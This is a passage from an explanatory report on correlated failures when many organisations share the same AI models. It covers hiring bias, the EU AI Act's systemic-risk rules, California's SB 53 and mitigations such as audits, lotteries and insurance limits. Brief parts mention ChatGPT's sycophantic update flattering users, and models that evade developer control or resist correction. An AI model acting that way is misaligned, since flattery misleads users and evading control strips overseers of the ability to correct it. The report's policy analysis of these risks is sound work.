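Those who worry more can reply that waiting for clear evidence is risky because trust takes a long time to rebuild. People who have stopped believing an outlet tend to stop reading it, so they don't see when it gets things right. A reader who goes from one story a day to one a month needs two and a half years to see as many stories as they used to see in a month. A job applicant whom a shared algorithm ranks too low can have the same problem, because employers who reject the applicant don't see how well they would have done the job.

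This is a plausible mechanism, but there is little direct evidence on how fast trust in news recovers. News habits suggest that some lost readers will be hard to win back. According to the Reuters Institute, 42 per cent of people sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29 per cent in 2017. Among people aged 18 to 24 who hadn't read a newspaper in the past week, 56 per cent had never read one regularly, so newspapers would have to earn their trust for the first time.

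Corrections may not fully repair the damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes lowered support for the politicians they targeted, even when viewers suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks did not undo all of the harm. The study concerned individual politicians' reputations. Trust in news may be even harder to repair, because someone who doubts news in general may also doubt the correction.

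## How the cases compare, and what would reduce the harm

OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update in less than a week, but lost trust may take years to rebuild. The other cases also differ in how visible the problem was, how long it lasted and whether it harmed anyone outside an experiment.

| Case | What was shared | Trigger | Who could see the problem | Time to repair | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
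| pymetrics at 156 employers | Games, stored results and a training method | Routine applications | The vendor, and researchers with its records | No repair reported | Observed for real applicants, without the final hiring decisions |
| Age bias in ten language models | A similar bias, possibly from similar post-training | A choice between two candidates | Anyone who compares many matched candidates | No repair reported | Experiment with invented candidates |
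| Language-model traders | One model and the same false commentary | The commentary | A trader with independent information | Not applicable | Simulated |
| Waymo's stalled cars | Driving software and remote staff | A power cut | Anyone on the street | Hours to clear the cars, and three days to announce an update | Observed |
| ChatGPT's sycophantic update | One model | A change to post-training | Users | About five days | Observed, with harm known only from individual conversations |
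| Dutch voting advice | A similar skew of unknown origin | A request for a suitable party | Anyone who tests many voter profiles | No repair reported | Real chatbots, imaginary voters |
| Errors in news answers | Outdated or misread sources | Questions about the news | People who already know the story | Some improvement within six months | Real assistants, with the effect on readers unknown |

People noticed the stalled cars and the flattering chatbot without any special test, but someone had to compare many results to find the biases. An employer that used pymetrics saw only its own applicants, so it could not know that other employers were rejecting the same people. Shelby describes the same difficulty in finance, where firms that rely on one model supplier cannot see their shared dependence from their own position or remove it with their own controls.

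The developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and those customers may not know the weaknesses, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of how regulators could respond to AI that acts without human approval.

Waymo and OpenAI both acted within days. Each problem was visible and each company controlled the whole system, so we can't tell from these cases whether visibility or control mattered more for a fast repair.

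None of the cases combines a general-purpose model, many separate organisations and a measured harm. The pymetrics study covers many organisations but only narrow classifiers, while the ChatGPT update involved a general-purpose model in one company's product. In several cases, the organisations or systems shared something besides a model, such as stored game results, remote staff or a false news feed. Replacing the model would not have removed those common causes.

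### Systemic risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under these rules if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on a model. Under this definition, the harm doesn't have to involve deaths or come from a single event.

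The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers can meet these rules. Signing it is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, developers can rely on its safety chapter to comply with the Act. That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
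- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

### How discrimination left the list

Earlier drafts of the Code gave bias more prominence. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the first draft listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination. It also mentioned election interference and loss of trust in the media under persuasion and manipulation.

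The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept large-scale illegal discrimination as one of five risks. One of its examples was a model that passes discriminatory patterns to many products built on it, which closely resembles the correlated bias in the Berkeley list. The draft would also have required developers to consider the danger of a whole system relying on a few models.

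The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list. The drafters argued that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with it better. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, disputed this, pointing out that most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. A company that builds a recruitment tool would then have to deal with a bias it did not create and may be unable to remove.

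The drafters had also read the Act as covering only risks from the most advanced capabilities. CDT replied that greater scale can worsen discrimination. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against people who used it. This is a good counterexample to the idea that bias is unrelated to capability, but it concerns one dialect and doesn't show that larger models are more biased in general.

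The final Code lists non-discrimination as only one of many examples that developers draw on when they look for further risks. It also lists discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and the number of people and businesses using a model as possible sources of risk. A developer could therefore still decide that correlated bias is a systemic risk, but the Code doesn't classify it as one. The list of risks no longer includes the warning about reliance on a few models.

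The Code does name harm to democracy as a possible result of harmful manipulation. But it defines manipulation as "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, and the skewed Dutch voting advice might not qualify because nobody seems to have intended it. The first draft mentioned loss of trust in the media, but the final list omits it.

### What the EU can now enforce

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also demand documents and order corrections, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. Companies that build products on a model can file a complaint if they think its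 developer has broken the rules. This could help with correlated failures, because complaints from several companies about the same fault would reach one office.

The Commission may struggle to investigate many such complaints. Shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

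The drafters' reason for leaving discrimination to other rules has also weakened. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. Shelby's timetable of the changes shows that recruitment systems are among those affected. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but it usually requires someone to notice the discrimination and bring a case.

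### California's test: catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies much more narrowly, to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following in that incident:

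- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The table applies both laws to the age bias in language models and to the ChatGPT update. It assumes that many employers use the biased models to choose whom to interview.

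| Legal condition | Shared age bias in hiring | ChatGPT's sycophantic update |
|---|---|---|
| EU: specific to the most advanced capabilities | Doubtful, because fairly small models have the bias | Doubtful, because a weaker model can also flatter people |
| EU: significant impact through reach or harm | Yes, on the right to equal treatment | Probably, with about 500 million weekly users |
| EU: able to spread through products built on the model | Yes | Yes, if other products used the same version |
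| SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | No | None known |
| SB 53: weapons help, serious unsupervised crime or loss of control | No | No |

Neither case comes close to meeting the test in California's SB 53. Even if the update had led 60 people to injure themselves seriously, the injuries would probably not have happened in a single incident. The law would also exclude many accidents as expensive as the CrowdStrike failure, because a faulty model can stop thousands of businesses without attacking anyone or escaping control.

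Under the EU's test, both cases depend on how strictly a regulator reads the word "specific". If a risk must come from abilities that only the most advanced models have, both cases probably fail the test. But according to the Act's introductory text, reproduced in full in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), systemic risk also increases with a model's reach, and harmful bias is among the risks that deserve attention. On that broader reading, an ordinary fault could become a systemic risk because an advanced model carries it into so many products.

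### What should count as catastrophic

People who want to reserve the word "catastrophic" for mass death or loss of control can point out that such harms may be impossible to reverse. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering model, but a pandemic can't be undone that way, and a model that has escaped control might resist correction. A narrow definition also makes it easier to decide when to stop a release. If every serious social problem counted as a catastrophe, a developer would have to treat a biased screening tool as the same kind of emergency as a model that helps build a biological weapon.

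Deaths and property damage are also easier to count than lost trust. A company can't tell in advance whether it will break a rule against "catastrophic" damage to democracy unless the rule defines how much damage counts as catastrophic.

A law that considers one incident at a time can't capture harm that builds up gradually. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic documents and found that researchers tend to describe systemic risks from AI as cumulative rather than sudden. The review doesn't establish how likely these risks are, but if that description is right, waiting for a single dramatic event could mean missing most of the harm.

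Suppose a shared bias keeps 200,000 people out of work for three extra months, and each loses £2,000 a month. Together they lose £1.2 billion, although no single rejection would make the news. If the number of jobs is fixed, however, other people earn that money instead, so society as a whole loses much less than £1.2 billion, even though the bias is unfair to 200,000 people.

Adding up small harms can also give strange results. If a fault wastes one minute for each of 500 million users, they lose about 950 years in total, or roughly 12 lifetimes. Few people would think that is as bad as 12 deaths. The argument for adding up is stronger when the small harms fall on the same people, because one rejection is a nuisance but someone can lose their home after a hundred. Correlation makes harms more likely to fall on the same people.

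Different users of the word also need different thresholds. Trout and colleagues say that insurers call a loss catastrophic from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars, because losses of that size threaten their finances. They use a separate term, "societal-scale", for disasters beyond the low tens of billions of dollars, which private insurers could not cover. The CrowdStrike failure was a catastrophe by the insurers' standard, but would not count as one under SB 53.

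The Berkeley list covers severe impacts as well as catastrophic ones, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Correlated bias can be severe enough to justify testing and repair even if it doesn't belong in the same category as a biological attack. Defining "catastrophic" narrowly does harm only if lawmakers treat everything outside the definition as unimportant.

### More suppliers

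Any organisation can buy models from more than one developer. Trout and colleagues report that most companies building AI applications already keep a backup model from another developer. Developers also run several families of models, which can fail in different ways. A backup works well in an outage because the company knows when to switch.

Pairing models from different families works less well against wrong answers, which a company may not notice. It barely changed how many false statements both models accepted. A buyer should therefore test candidate models on its own past cases and count how often they fail together, instead of assuming a different brand provides protection.

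Backups can also fail when everyone needs them at once. If two developers each serve half the market and one's systems fail, the other faces twice its usual demand. Shelby recommends that financial firms rank their AI systems by how critical and how replaceable each one is, and plan how to continue without them. For the most critical services, a fallback that doesn't use AI would avoid shared model errors, but the organisation would have to keep enough trained staff to run it.

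Regulators that collect data on suppliers across a whole sector can see how much the sector depends on each one, which individual firms can't easily see. They could then limit how far essential services rely on one developer. Such a limit would protect against one company's outage or faulty update, but would do little about a bias that several developers share.

### Randomised decisions

Employers could make their screening partly random, as the philosopher Kathleen Creel has proposed. They might interview everyone with a high score and choose by lottery among those near the cutoff.

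Suppose five employers use the same model, and it places an applicant just below the cutoff at all of them. The applicant gets no interviews. If each employer instead ran its own lottery that gave borderline applicants a 30 per cent chance of an interview, the applicant would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.7⁵).

Each employer's draw has to be separate. If a vendor gave each applicant one random number and reused it for every employer, as pymetrics reused game results, an unlucky applicant would lose all five lotteries. An employer can easily run its own draw, while a vendor would have to generate a new number for each application.

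A lottery spreads interviews more widely, but it doesn't create jobs or help people whom a biased model places far below the cutoff. Random choice is also unsuitable where a correct answer exists and a mistake is dangerous, so a hospital shouldn't randomize diagnoses to make its errors differ from those of other hospitals.

### Varied post-training data

Bone and colleagues suggested that developers write their own examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage where the age penalty nearly doubled in the one model the researchers followed.

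Only developers, or companies that fine-tune a model themselves, can make this change. It could fail if the bias comes from the text that base models learn from. It could also fail if developers all generate their examples with the same powerful model, because the examples might carry that model's biases.

A developer could test whether new training examples reduce shared bias by training one copy of a base model on public examples and another on new ones, then comparing both copies' hiring choices with those of competitors' models. If the copy trained on new examples agreed less with those models about older candidates but matched skills to jobs just as well, the new examples would be worth their cost.

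Using a variety of models would still not make any of them fair. An applicant is better off facing ten models with different biases than ten with the same bias, but an employer that uses any of them still treats some people unfairly. It would be better to remove the age penalty than to have it vary from model to model.

### Training for uncorrelated errors

Cohen and colleagues asked whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. A model might be wrong about someone because the dataset is misleading about people like them, or because the random choices made during training turned out badly. Repeating the training with new random choices can help only in the second case.

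Their method requires a "replicable" training procedure. If the random choices stay the same, such a procedure gives the same answer about a person on almost any dataset drawn from the same population. Because the dataset hardly affects the answer, most errors must come from the random choices. The developer can change those choices for each model, so replicability need not make the models more alike.

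Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that is wrong about a particular person. Let ρ be the largest chance that two datasets lead to different answers about that person when the random choices are the same. Here ρ measures instability, not the correlation it stood for in the variance formula. If q is below one half and the developer trains k models on the same data, Cohen and colleagues prove that

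P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. If q is 10 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, the expression in brackets is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. For at least 90 per cent of datasets, the chance that five models are all wrong about the person is then at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If five lenders all used the same model, the chance would be 10 per cent.

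The method needs much more data than ordinary training, and the amount rises steeply as ρ falls. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it less practical than giving each model its own batch of data, unless the developer needs a replicable procedure for another reason. With five separate batches, each large enough to keep q at 10 per cent, the chance that all five models err is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

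Neither approach can compensate for people who are missing from all the data. If a group makes up one person in a thousand, a developer needs data from about 4,600 people to reduce the chance of missing it completely to 1 per cent, and from about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1 per cent. Dividing 5,000 records among five lenders doesn't help. The chance that all five miss the group is 0.7 per cent, the same as for the full dataset, and each lender is much more likely to miss it than if it had all the records.

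A vendor that trains small classifiers for many clients could try separate batches now. The method is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because few developers could afford to train five of them from scratch. The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues leave for later work the case where models share a pretrained component. They also ran no experiments, so nobody yet knows how much the method would help real applicants.

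### Staged release with rollback

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model to a few users and expands access as monitoring gives it more confidence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers complete these stages before publishing a model's weights, since they can't recall the weights afterwards.

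If OpenAI had first released its sycophantic update to 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, the update would have reached about 5 million people. Assuming one harmful decision per 100,000 users, it would have led to 50 harmful decisions instead of 5,000.

The benefit of a gradual release depends on what the developer measures at each stage. OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering model, so a slower release judged only by their ratings might still have reached all users. A slight bias in hiring could also pass every stage, because individual users wouldn't notice it. A gradual release would have revealed the weakness in Waymo's system only if a large power cut had happened during an early stage. Simulating rare conditions is a better way to find such faults.

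Rolling back a model also affects all its users at once. Trout and colleagues note that when a developer withdraws a widely used model, the risks facing many businesses may change at the same time. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the old version available for a while, unless it is dangerous.

Expert support for staged release is weaker than for some other measures. Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce systemic risks, and staged release was not among the eight they prioritised. Incident reporting received 70 to 91 per cent agreement, depending on the risk, and independent audits before release received 62 to 87 per cent. These figures reflect opinions and don't measure how much harm was prevented. Uuk and colleagues also assumed that the law would require each measure and that developers would carry it out well, and only 8 per cent of the experts came from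 industry.

### Audits across deployers

An audit across deployers follows the same people, or the same kinds of cases, through many organisations. In hiring, the auditor would test each position separately for adverse impact, then compare the share of applicants whom every employer rejected with the share expected from applicants' qualifications. The pymetrics study shows that testing each position is feasible and can reveal gaps that don't appear in pooled figures. The comparison with expected rejections remains difficult because few datasets contain a good independent measure of qualifications.

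A vendor with many clients could run such an audit on its own records, but it may not want to publish the results. Workday, for example, did not have to hand over its bias tests in the lawsuit against it. Regulators could require vendors to give independent researchers access to the records, with names replaced by codes to protect applicants. The audit would still miss people who apply through several vendors unless the auditor could link their records across vendors.

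Auditing a general-purpose model would require the developer to identify which version each customer used, and the customers to report the decisions they made with it and the consequences. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to what each company knows, controls and could prevent. Under such a rule, an employer would be responsible for how it used a model's scores, and the developer would be responsible for failing to disclose a known bias.

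Incident reports could reveal some shared faults without a full audit. Trout and colleagues propose a common database for insurers that records which model was involved in each failure. Ten companies might each dismiss a strange error as bad luck, but ten reports about the same model would suggest a common cause. Insurers have often kept such data to themselves for a pricing advantage, so Trout and colleagues think governments will probably have to require some reporting.

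The EU's Code already asks signatories to report serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental-rights law within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. It lets them group similar incidents in one report. But developers can report only what they know about, and a rejected applicant may not know that an employer used AI, let alone which model.

Audits should also continue after a model is put into use. Shelby recommends that firms monitor whether a model's inputs have changed and whether its predictions remain accurate, and decide in advance how much error counts as a failure. A bank could then stop using a lending model that had become unreliable, even if it still answered every request. If several banks reported such failures to their regulator, the regulator could check whether they shared a supplier.

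### Insurers' limits on one model

An insurer can limit how much it would have to pay if one model failed. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies for up to £1 million each, and 400 of them depend on the same model. A fault that affected all 400 could cost the insurer £400 million. The insurer could refuse to cover more than 100 companies that use that model, charge more for any beyond the first 100, or exclude losses that start with the model's developer.

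An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves its customers with the loss. A higher premium is more likely to reduce harm, because it gives companies a reason to use a different model or add safeguards. Insurers could also require customers to meet a safety standard, as they have for electrical equipment. In 1894, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test such equipment, and its mark became a common condition for insurance.

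Insurers would find it difficult to set strict limits on each developer's share of their policies while three developers supply more than 80 per cent of deployments. If an insurer's customers matched that market and the insurer capped each developer's models at 20 per cent of policies, the three could account for only 60 per cent, and at least a quarter of their users would have to switch or go without cover. If the alternative models made the same mistakes, the insurer could meet its limits and still face many claims at once.

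Insurers would first need to know which models their customers use. Trout and colleagues cite a March 2026 estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents lies in policies that don't explicitly deal with AI. To enforce an exclusion, an insurer would also need detailed logs to establish whether a loss began with the model or with the customer's own software.

Insurance is least useful for harms that are hardest to trace to one victim. Trout and colleagues regard diffuse harms to society as uninsurable because nobody can sue over them. An insurer may therefore press a company to prevent a costly outage, but it has little financial reason to stop a chatbot from steering voters towards two parties or making people doubt accurate news.
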